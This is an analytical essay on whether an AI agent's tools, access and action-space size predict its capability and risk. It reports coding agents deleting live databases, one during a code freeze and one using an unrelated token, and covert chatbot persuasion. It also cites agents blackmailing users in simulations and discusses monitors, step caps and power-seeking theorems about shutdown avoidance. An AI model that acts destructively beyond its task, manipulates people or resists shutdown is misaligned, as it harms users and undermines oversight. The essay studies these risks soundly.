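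Training is the best explanation for the progress on OSWorld, where the controls stayed the same. Aggarwal and Welleck describe how developers trained the agents. Button positions can be read from the software itself, so developers could automatically produce huge numbers of screenshots labelled with the right places to click. They then used reinforcement learning to train agents in practice environments where a program checks the result.

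The evidence doesn't separate the effects of this specialised training from those of general improvements in reasoning over the same period. XLANG Lab noted in 2025 that general models were getting better at using computers even without training for that purpose. Using the same model for every interface doesn't solve this problem either, because its developer may have trained it much more on one interface than another. A fair test would require giving copies of one model equal amounts of practice with each interface, which would be expensive.

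For forecasting, this means a model's abilities can appear to jump when only its interface has changed. Replacing the fixed tools with one general tool raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 39.2% to 79.2% without further training.

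## What tools and access add to the risk

Better tools let an agent finish more tasks, but also do more damage when it makes a mistake or follows a harmful instruction. The reach claim is about this second effect. A proper test would compare accident rates for agents that differ only in their tools, but those rates don't seem to exist. The available evidence consists of a large count of the tools people give to agents, a few accidents with fairly well-known causes, and experiments on systems that can only write text.

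### Five attributes of a tool

According to Stein, an agent's tools define its action space. For example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive files only if the user has enabled a Google Drive tool, a browser tool with login details, or a code tool with an access key. On Stein's account, a model's tools determine whether any tendency to misbehave turns into harmful actions.

Stein names five attributes of tools that expand an action space and add to the risk:

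| Attribute | Lower risk | Higher risk | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct impact | Reads a database | Sends emails or moves money | Mistakes change something outside the agent |
| Generality | Connects to one service | Controls a browser or runs any code | The agent can do more and meets more hostile text |
| Stakes | Submits feedback | Trades cryptocurrency | Each mistake costs more |
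| Scale | A few tasks in one country | Many kinds of work worldwide | One fault can appear in many places at once |
| Authorship | People wrote the tool | An AI coding agent helped write it | Tools can multiply faster than people can check them |

Only generality has much to do with how many choices an agent has. The other attributes mostly concern what those choices can change and how widely, so Stein's "action space" is closer to an agent's reach than to its set of choices.

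### What people install

Stein collected tools from public MCP servers, which are small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools. The search found 73,338 candidate servers on GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. After Stein removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and entries that were not servers, 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools remained.

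Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into those for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent). People with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of the tools without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 81% of the time. They agreed 72% of the time on whether a server was general-purpose, meaning it gave access to an unconstrained environment such as the web.

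To estimate use, Stein tracked monthly downloads for the 3,854 servers that had download records.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools from registered companies, share of those companies' downloads | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers with signs of AI authorship | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
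| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of all servers published, so their growing share of downloads reflects what people chose to install. About 94% of general-purpose downloads included tools for action, mostly for controlling a browser or computer or running code.

The number of public tools also rose 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, so someone who wants to give an agent a new ability can increasingly find a ready-made tool for it. The figure doesn't measure any particular agent's action space, because an agent has only the tools that someone has connected to it.

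Downloads are a rough measure of use. Installing a server on a new machine counts as a download, but calling an installed copy a thousand times adds nothing to the count. Stein also assumes that each installation means one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading files and another for editing them, a download adds one to each tool's count, even if the agent never edits anything. The 65% is therefore closer to the share of installed tools that can change something than to the share of agents' steps that changed something.

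The download figures also leave out private tools and those that run on a company's own servers, and they overrepresent programmers. Software tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded. For general-purpose tools, even perfect records of use would leave much of the risk unknown, because an agent can use a browser to check the weather or to empty a bank account.

Stein's study is good evidence that people are giving agents more reach. It can't show that the extra reach has caused more harm, because it didn't measure harm.

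### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Crane, the company's founder, wrote that a single request to Railway, its cloud provider, erased the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't realised it also gave permission to delete live data. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

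The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back. It also notes that some details come from the chatbot's own explanation and may be unreliable.

The accident required a token that allowed deletion, because Railway would have refused the same request without one. But the agent could already write that request before it found the token, so finding it didn't increase the nominal size of the agent's action space. Similarly, giving an agent an administrator's password doesn't change how many different commands it can write.

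In a similar accident in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that this happened during a code freeze, when the agent had instructions not to change anything. The agent's job was to develop an app, but it also had permission to change the database that the finished app used, and the instructions did not remove that permission. Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones so that an agent could no longer make this kind of change.

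Stein blames such accidents on tools for irreversible actions. Yet Replit also recovered its customer's data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Whether a deletion can be undone depends less on the command than on whether the agent can delete every copy of the data. PocketOS was more exposed because Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data.

Both accidents support the narrow form of the reach claim, which compares an agent with the same agent plus one more permission. In each case, an ordinary mistake became serious because the agent had access that its task didn't require. Two cases can't show how common such accidents are, especially since the same mistake without the extra permission just produces an error message and rarely gets reported in the news.

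### One action can outweigh a thousand

Suppose an agent edits a thousand documents a day, and 1% of the edits contain a mistake that costs $1 to correct. The expected loss is $10 a day. Suppose the agent also runs a daily clean-up command that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying data worth $1 million. That command adds an expected loss of $100 a day, ten times as much as all the edits together. Expected loss understates the difference if the company couldn't survive losing the data.

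Counting actions would make the editing look a thousand times more important. Stein's measure of stakes is better but coarse, because it rates the occupation a tool supports. It relies on a US government survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's finances and reputation. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems, and the PocketOS deletion would probably fall into that category. Some tools for high-stakes occupations do fairly minor jobs. The medical tools in the study, for instance, can process images but can't authorise prescriptions.

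Stein suggests that future studies could sort actions by how long their effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. This would be harder to automate, because the answer often depends on the user's setup. For example, a delete command does far more damage in a company without separate backups.

### Why AlphaGo never made threats

A system can also act through the people who see its output. AlphaGo's human opponents saw every stone it placed. In principle, using only moves in its action space, it could have spelled out a death threat with its stones to frighten an opponent into resigning.

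More computing power or a larger board with room for longer messages would not have led AlphaGo to try to intimidate its opponent. It had learned from records of good play and from games against itself. These contained no examples of a pattern of stones frightening a player, so its model of the game included nothing about human fear. If it had trained against accurate simulations of people, it might well have learned to intimidate them.

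AlphaGo shows that an agent will not necessarily find every harmful use of its actions, even with time. An agent is unlikely to deliberately use an action to cause harm if nothing in its training connects the action with that result. It can still cause harm by accident. The PocketOS agent, for example, did not need to understand what it was deleting to cause harm.

Language models know far more than AlphaGo did about how to influence people. Their training text is full of threats, sales pitches and political arguments, often along with people's reactions. Stein cites simulations in which AI agents blackmailed their users. An agent that only writes text can therefore have much more influence than AlphaGo did, even though both depend on a person to act on their output.

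### Persuasion as a form of action

Text can have consequences even when no one intends it to persuade. Osogami gives the example of lawyers who filed a court document citing cases invented by ChatGPT, which had no way to send anything to a court itself.

The best evidence on deliberate persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers measured each effect against a chat about a non-political subject.

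The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
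| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

As coaching, the debaters practised with the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence. Participants gave more real money in response to text alone, though only small sums they had just received.

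Everyone in these chats could take only one kind of action, sending a message. The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

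Limiting message length shrinks the action space, so this result gives the reach claim some support from a system with no tools. But the researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The remaining differences between persuaders came from skill. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that models differ in persuasiveness. Among seven leading models, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

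When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

Persuasion is also much weaker when the subject has to come up naturally. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

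Eight weeks of covert arguments moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was statistically detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

The main obstacle to covert persuasion was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention. Those who did see the arguments still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. Passing remarks are not very persuasive, and the median covert conversation contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say the chatbot seemed biased, and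 less willing to keep using it.

In both groups, the chatbot could write any text to the same kind of person, so the size of its action space can't explain the difference between 1 point and 21. A text-only system's reach depends heavily on how much attention people give it, and the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were paid to engage with one for a median of 14 minutes. Even so, an effect of 1 point could matter in a close election if a widely used chatbot produced it.

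### Is an AI dangerous before anyone connects it?

Access adds a lot to the risk, but Karl von Wendt (2022), in *Where are the red lines for AI?*, argues that a model without it isn't necessarily safe. He looked for features that a law could use to prohibit dangerous AI systems before anyone builds them. His candidates include the breadth of a system's abilities, its knowledge of the world, its computing power, and its awareness of itself as part of the situation it is planning for.

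He leaves out connections to the internet, sensors, robots or people because someone could add them later without changing the system itself. A system that would be dangerous with those connections, he argues, is dangerous without them, just as dynamite is dangerous before anyone lights it. In his view, restricting access can contain a dangerous system but isn't evidence that the system is safe.

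A commenter objects to the analogy with dynamite, which can explode as soon as it leaves the factory. A learning system, the commenter argues, starts with little ability to change the world and develops it by interacting with the world through many inputs and outputs. On this view, these connections help create the danger, so a law meant to stop anyone from building dangerous AI should restrict them during training.

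Von Wendt replies that he is only claiming that the same AI is dangerous with or without access. That claim is compatible with the commenter's point, because von Wendt is describing a finished system and the commenter is describing how such a system comes to exist. They disagree about whether an AI can develop dangerous abilities without much direct contact with the world.

Language models have shown that a record of other people's contact with the world can substitute for direct contact, at least to a large extent. Most of their knowledge comes from text and images that people had already produced. The general-purpose models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments beat professional canvassers, even though the models had never canvassed door to door.

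But the commenter was partly right. Practice with feedback helped agents use computers better, and robots still struggle with some physical skills that are hard to describe in text. Direct interaction seems to improve skills that a model already has in rough form, and it may be essential for some physical ones.

Experience with tools supports von Wendt's main point. The office-task tests showed that a model can become much more capable when only its tools change. With 177,000 tools publicly available, a developer who tests a model without tools can't assume that users won't add them.

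But his argument shouldn't be used to dismiss limits on access. People who store dynamite keep the detonators somewhere else, which prevents accidents even though the dynamite is just as explosive. A developer deciding whether to release a model should judge it by the most powerful tools that users are likely to connect. A company deciding whether to use that model for a particular job can judge the risk by the access it plans to give, provided it knows, as PocketOS did not, what each permission allows.

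### Limiting the number of unsupervised steps

Osogami's cap on unsupervised steps is meant to prevent human extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes. Designers can leave obviously dangerous single actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, out of an agent's action space, so the cap addresses dangerous sequences of the remaining actions.

He considers several alternatives and finds problems with each. Some existing safety methods check whether an agent's actions would make certain situations unreachable or certain goals unachievable. They work in small simulated worlds but require someone to observe the environment's full state, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

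Limits on the computation an agent uses while working would also be hard to apply. Some models need far less computation than others for the same result, and an agent can store the results of one run and use them in the next. Several agents may work on the same problem in parallel, perhaps without their operators knowing about each other.

Under Osogami's scheme, a developer would give the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, the maximum number it may take before a person intervenes, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, leaving out internal steps such as writing individual tokens while reasoning. This partly answers the objection that a developer can choose what counts as one action.

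In the formal argument for the scheme, each action sequence has an unknown risk, and any value up to 0 is acceptable. Osogami assumes that the risks of two sequences never differ by more than the distance between them, which in the simplest version is the difference in their lengths. If a tested sequence has a risk of at most −ε, any sequence within a distance of ε has a risk of at most −ε + ε = 0, which is acceptable. With ε set to 1, evidence about sequences of T−1 steps justifies allowing T steps.

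The weak point in Osogami's argument is the assumption that risk rises gradually. At PocketOS, one request during a routine task caused the loss of a company's data, so even a limit of one external action would not have prevented it. That accident was far smaller than the catastrophes that concern Osogami, but it shows how suddenly risk can jump. He acknowledges that his assumptions fail if any single action can cause a catastrophe, and says designers must exclude such actions. They can do this only if they know what every action can do and what every permission allows, so an accurate list of permissions may protect people more than the limit on steps.

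The scheme also doesn't account for an agent's starting situation. Osogami wants a permitted sequence to be safe from any normal starting point, and suggests that the starting point may matter less over time. This is true of systems that eventually return to their usual pattern whatever happens to them. He grants that real environments rarely do this. For example, a system whose database has been permanently deleted can't return to its earlier state.

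In the simplest version, regulators would raise the limit one step at a time. If they tested each new limit for a month, going from 10 steps to 1,000 would take more than 82 years. Osogami says that slowing the growth of autonomy is intentional. Regulators could move faster by allowing larger increases, but they would then rely more on the assumption that risk rises gradually.

Many people who deploy agents already set short limits. In a survey Stein cites, 68% typically allowed at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such limits give people regular chances to notice a mistake that develops slowly. They would do little to prevent persuasion, since the median conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments took only six turns.

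The scheme is harder to apply to several agents. Osogami proposes counting all their actions as one connected structure, which is feasible if a central program coordinates them or if they report their actions to each other. But agents run by different companies can affect each other unintentionally, for example by trading in the same market. Each could stay within its own limit while their combined actions far exceeded it, and Osogami says he has no solution to this.

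## Measuring what an agent can influence instead of counting its actions

Counting an agent's actions misses changes such as gaining the access token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure an agent's influence directly. Most were not meant to forecast danger, but they avoid some of the problems with counting actions.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which is the greatest possible mutual information between a sequence of an agent's actions and the resulting state. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If a light is equally likely to be on or off, our uncertainty about it is one bit. The mutual information between the switch and the light is one bit if we can always tell from the switch whether the light is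 on, zero if the switch is disconnected, and about 0.53 bits if the light does the opposite of the switch setting one time in ten.

When the same action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose a game has 18 buttons that lead to only four distinct outcomes. The agent's empowerment is log2(4), or 2 bits, although specifying one of 18 buttons takes about 4.2 bits. Duplicate and useless buttons enlarge the action space without increasing empowerment.

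The word "greatest" matters when some outcomes have more buttons than others. If 15 of the 18 buttons lead to one outcome and each of the other three leads to its own, pressing at random gives 0.9 bits of mutual information. An agent that aims for each outcome equally often gets 2 bits. Empowerment uses the higher figure because it is a measure of possibility and not of actual reward, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts it.

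The gap is wider for longer sequences. Ten presses in the four-button maze allow about a million sequences, or 20 bits, but the player can only end up on one of 25 squares. Empowerment over ten steps is therefore at most 4.6 bits.

Empowerment removes the arbitrary choice of how to count actions, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as different. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state that count. An agent that can only move the cursor has 21 bits of empowerment if the sensor covers every pixel on the screen, but none if it covers only saved files.

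An agent's influence is usually measured by how much it can change what it later perceives. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines the measure this way. In a maze with a locked door, if the screen shows only the player's square, opening the door adds nothing to the player's measured influence until the player walks through it. This is a poor measure of danger, since an agent can do great damage that it never sees.

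### What an agent has to know to control something

Influence also depends on observation. In the 1950s, the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described one limit as the law of requisite variety. Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose a machine can have eight kinds of fault and a controller has two responses. If different faults always lead to different results under the same response, each result can come from at most two faults, one for each response. The controller therefore can't reduce the eight faults to fewer than four results.

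This supports part of the capability claim, since some jobs require a minimum number of responses. But an agent that uses a computer can often reach that minimum by pressing a few buttons in different orders, so the law rarely rules out much for it.

Having enough responses is no use to a controller that doesn't know which one to choose. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observation can help. They measured disorder as entropy, the uncertainty in bits about a system's state, and showed that:

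ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in disorder that a controller achieves when it can observe the system, and ΔH_open is the most it could achieve without observing it. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller, which measures how much information the controller has about that state. Each bit of this information can increase the reduction in disorder by at most one bit.

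Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller can either leave it or turn it over. Without looking, the controller can't improve the odds, so ΔH_open is zero. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the coin shows heads, which removes one bit of disorder. If what it sees is wrong one time in ten, it gains about 0.53 bits. It can then make the coin show heads 90% of the time, which removes the same 0.53 bits of disorder.

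If we add a third action that always sets the coin to heads, the controller no longer needs to look at the coin. Touchette and Lloyd note that information about the starting state is unnecessary when an action forces different starting states into the same final state. Deleting a database is such an action, because the result is the same whatever the database contained. Correcting one wrong figure, however, requires knowing where it is and what it should be. A narrow observation space therefore limits an agent's ability to make precise changes more than its ability to destroy things.

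The bound gives little information about long tasks because it covers only a single step, and *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps "very weak". The blind term is also a best case. According to *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, it is the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution, and the controller may face a different distribution from the one that gives this maximum.

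### Estimating the empowerment of language model agents

Calculating empowerment exactly requires a list of the states each action can lead to, which nobody has for the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) estimates empowerment from records of what agents did.

They changed the definition of empowerment to make this possible. Their "effective empowerment" is the average mutual information between the action an agent actually takes and a later state, given the current state. Original empowerment measures what an interface makes possible, while the effective version also depends on how well the agent uses it.

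Their estimator, EELMA, works in four steps:

1. Record many attempts and convert each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" come out close together.
2. Train one network to pick out the observation that really came later from a set that includes observations from other attempts, using only the current observation.
3. Train a second network to do the same using both the current observation and the action.
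4. Subtract the first network's score for the true later observation from the second's, and average the differences.

If knowing the action makes the true future twice as likely, that step contributes one bit.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two text games small enough for the researchers to calculate the true values. In one, the agent moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes in the way, and in the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks between three rods. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values across individual states. When the researchers described the same states in varied wording, simple counting had typical errors of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA.

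Empowerment was low where fixed boxes enclosed the agent and higher where it could walk out or push the boxes. Removing the instruction to reason before acting also cut effective empowerment, from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 on the disks, even though the available moves stayed the same. Adding boxes or disks lowered the share of possible empowerment that agents achieved, and their scores fell too.

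The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, and τ-bench, in which agents handle customer service requests by calling tools. Song and colleagues compared empowerment with reward, giving less reward for successes that took more steps.

| Test | Models compared | Relationship between empowerment and reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit, shop administration | 4 | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
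| WebArena: shopping | 4 | Flat |
| WebArena: all four sites pooled | 4 | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | 3 | Same order |
| τ-bench: retail | 3 | Reversed |

The correlations are strong partly because the reward takes the number of steps into account. GPT-4o had higher empowerment than o3 on all four WebArena sites and earned more reward. But o3 succeeded in 99 of 655 attempts and GPT-4o in 92, so empowerment ranks these two models in the wrong order by success rate. The correlation reversed in the retail test because all three models nearly always failed, and the smaller ones made up invalid tool calls that produced a variety of error messages. Each comparison covers only three or four models, all of them now old, and no independent test on newer models seems to have appeared by December 2026.

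The measure still did better than counting distinct actions or visited states. Measures of variety like these had correlations with reward between −0.04 and 0.16 on WebArena. On τ-bench, they tended to rank weaker models higher because more capable models made fewer distinct tool calls.

Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40% of its attempts it left the test copy of the site and visited real websites. Song and colleagues treat the score as artificially inflated, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well the model does its tasks. But the high score is a useful warning for someone watching for agents that go where they shouldn't.

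In another test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could manage a shop. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember one previous step, and in none of 20 without memory. EELMA's estimate of mutual information averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure reflects approximation error. The benchmark gave no reward for logging in, and EELMA was given no information that passwords matter.

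A monitor based on this method might therefore not need a list of suspicious actions to detect when an agent gains access, including through a token like the one at PocketOS. The evidence is an average over many attempts in one simulated shop, and it doesn't show how often such a monitor would raise false alarms. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment leaves out an agent's influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it would miss much of the risk from persuasion.

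### Whether agents tend to keep their options open

These measures describe what an agent could do, while a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) concerns what it would have reason to do. If the theorem applies to real agents, many of them would have a reason to protect or expand their influence.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

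Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each step's reward relative to the previous step's. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the first factor keeps the total finite.

Suppose an agent at a fork can shut down, enter a left room with one place to stay, or enter a right room with two. If every place has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the right room is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

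The proof starts with any reward function that makes the left room the better choice, and swaps the rewards of the places on the left with those of matching places on the right. The new function makes the right room better. So every function that favours left has a partner that favours right, but some functions that favour right have no partner that favours left. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour the side with more options.

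The argument requires the right side to contain a copy of everything on the left, and the agent to have no other route to either side. A related result for agents that optimize only their long-run average reward has looser conditions and covers shutdown. Shutdown is one final state, and most environments have many others. At the fork, the agent can settle in four places, including shutdown. If each is equally likely to have the highest reward, shutting down is best a quarter of the time.

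The move that leads to more power is not always the best one. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it is best for only a third of reward functions and a detour for the rest.

People often object that the theorem concerns optimal policies, which real training rarely produces. An optimal policy for an office computer, for example, would type every password correctly the first time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and show why it matters with an example in an appendix. The example has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an enormous number. With the same random rewards as before, the agent's power is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 once it has learned to reach all five. The increase comes entirely from skill, because the agent has the same options in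 each case.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli responded to the objection by extending the result to non-optimal agents, including some that learn. They argue that what matters is whether changing a setting such as the reward can redirect the agent towards many different outcomes. In a small example, they also strengthened "at least half" of reward functions to "at least three-quarters".

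Krakovna and Kramar examined shutdown avoidance in trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). An agent may never be shut down during training, so its training rewards can fit both a goal that favours shutdown and one that doesn't. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting leaves those training rewards unchanged. But the agent can collect the revisitable state's reward repeatedly, so avoiding shutdown tends to earn more reward if the agent cares enough about the future.

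These replies address optimality better than they address the counting of reward functions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would behave that way, the shutdown problem is easy to fix. But we can infer little about what agents want from the number of states if they would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same.

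The answer depends on how finely someone divides up the description, which is also the problem with counting actions. Thorstad also points out that an agent pursues its own goals, not rearranged versions of them, and that avoiding shutdown is far from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues themselves note that developers don't choose rewards at random. The theorem seems to give a good reason to check whether an agent resists shutdown, but not a probability that it will.

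Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that agents will pursue power, since power is useful for a wide range of goals. But without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of two options, such as more money or more computer access, gives it more power. Tarsney argues that the idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. It is therefore least informative about the ordinary agents people use today.

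### Why a disaster can count as one bit

These measures are flawed for forecasting harm mainly because they weight all outcomes equally. An agent that chooses among 1,024 desktop wallpapers has ten bits of empowerment, while an agent with a switch that either does nothing or shuts down a city's power supply has one bit.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how this could mislead an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment. In one example, the assistant can offer one of two interfaces for three steps. The first has seven useless switches, and the person can flip one or none at each step. That allows 8^3, or 512, histories, which is 9 bits. The second lets the person achieve one of four goals at any one of the three steps, or achieve none. That allows 13 histories,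 or 3.7 bits, so the assistant would choose the useless switches.

Mutual information also stays the same if someone relabels the outcomes. In another of their examples, a person achieves either of two goals 90% of the time. If someone rewires the interface so that trying for each goal produces the other, the person never succeeds, but an observer still learns 0.9 bits from the outcome about which goal the person wanted, the same as before. Swapping "save the file" and "wipe the server" would leave an agent's empowerment unchanged for the same reason.

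Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments without useless switches or crossed wires. Even in these favourable conditions, empowerment had an average rank correlation of only 0.58 with a score based on how well a person could achieve their goals, so influence is only a rough guide to useful influence.

### Weighting outcomes by harm

The simplest repair is to count only outcomes that matter, by choosing a sensor that reports whether a disaster has happened. This removes the wallpapers but still can't tell a small loss from a large one:

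| What the agent can do | Empowerment, all outcomes | Empowerment, "data lost or not" | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 1,024 wallpapers | 10 bits | 0 bits | $0 |
| Delete or keep a test database | 1 bit | 1 bit | $1,000 |
| Delete or keep a live database | 1 bit | 1 bit | $1 million |

The last column gives the most useful ranking, but it measures the greatest harm that any available sequence of actions could cause, rather than information. Turner and colleagues' V* becomes the same measure if the reward is harm. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports a similar generalisation in control theory, where Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's bound from entropy to a broad class of cost functions, though someone still has to supply the costs.

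Weighting by harm therefore corrects the ranking but gives up empowerment's main advantage, that it needs no list of goals. An assessor would need to know which harmful outcomes are possible, how bad each one is, and which actions lead to them. For a database, that includes knowing where the backups are. The worst case also doesn't show how likely the harm is. Estimating expected harm requires a forecast of what the agent will do, and records of past behaviour may contain no disasters to base it on.

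Another approach is to measure harm by how much empowerment people lose. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which programs that minimised another player's empowerment became hostile, while those that maximised it became helpful. This avoids having to assign a value to every outcome but, as the useless switches show, people could lose everything they care about while their empowerment rises.

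Heitzig and Potham measure how likely people would be to achieve each goal on a list if they tried. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this measure with empowerment. For harm, the list could include staying alive, keeping one's savings and being able to switch the agent off. It would probably be shorter than a list of every possible disaster, and useless switches would not raise the score. But the measure requires a model of how people pursue their goals, and it does not protect any goal missing from the list.

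Until someone builds and tests such a measure, empowerment is probably most useful for showing people which parts of an agent's activity to check. An estimate like EELMA's might flag the moment an agent logs in somewhere new. But passwords to a photo album and a payroll system could get similar scores, so someone who knows both systems would have to judge the danger.

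## How the size of the space compares with other ways of forecasting

Forecasters' main alternatives to the size of an agent's action and observation spaces are the length of task that agents can complete, the amount of computation used to train them, and direct tests of dangerous skills. Size is often easy to look up, so it would be a convenient addition if it has predictive value.

### A back-test on nine tasks

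The table ranks nine tasks from earlier sections by the nominal size of their action spaces and by the date AI reached roughly human level. Bits per episode are bits per step multiplied by the number of steps in one game, trip or task. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the smallest action space or earliest date.

| Task | Bits per step | Steps per episode | Bits per episode | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
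| Chess | 12.2 (4) | 80 | 980 (1) | 1997 (1) |
| Atari | 4.2 (1) | 3,600 | 15,000 (5) | February 2015 (2) |
| Go | 8.5 (2) | 150 | 1,300 (2) | March 2016 (3) |
| Dota 2 | 20.8 (6) | 20,000 | 420,000 (9) | April 2019 (4) |
| StarCraft II | 86.4 (9) | 1,600 | 140,000 (6) | October 2019 (5) |
| Driving a taxi | 16.0 (5) | 12,000 | 190,000 (7) | 2020 (6) |
| Minecraft | 26.9 (8) | 12,000 | 320,000 (8) | June 2022 (7) |
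| Computer use (OSWorld) | 21.0 (7) | 100 | 2,100 (3) | By June 2026 (8) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 12.0 (3) | 300 | 3,600 (4) | September 2026 (9) |

Several episode lengths are assumptions, including a five-minute Atari game, a ten-minute StarCraft II game, a 20-minute taxi trip with ten decisions a second, and 300 moves for an ARC-AGI-3 game. Moderate changes to these lengths make little difference.

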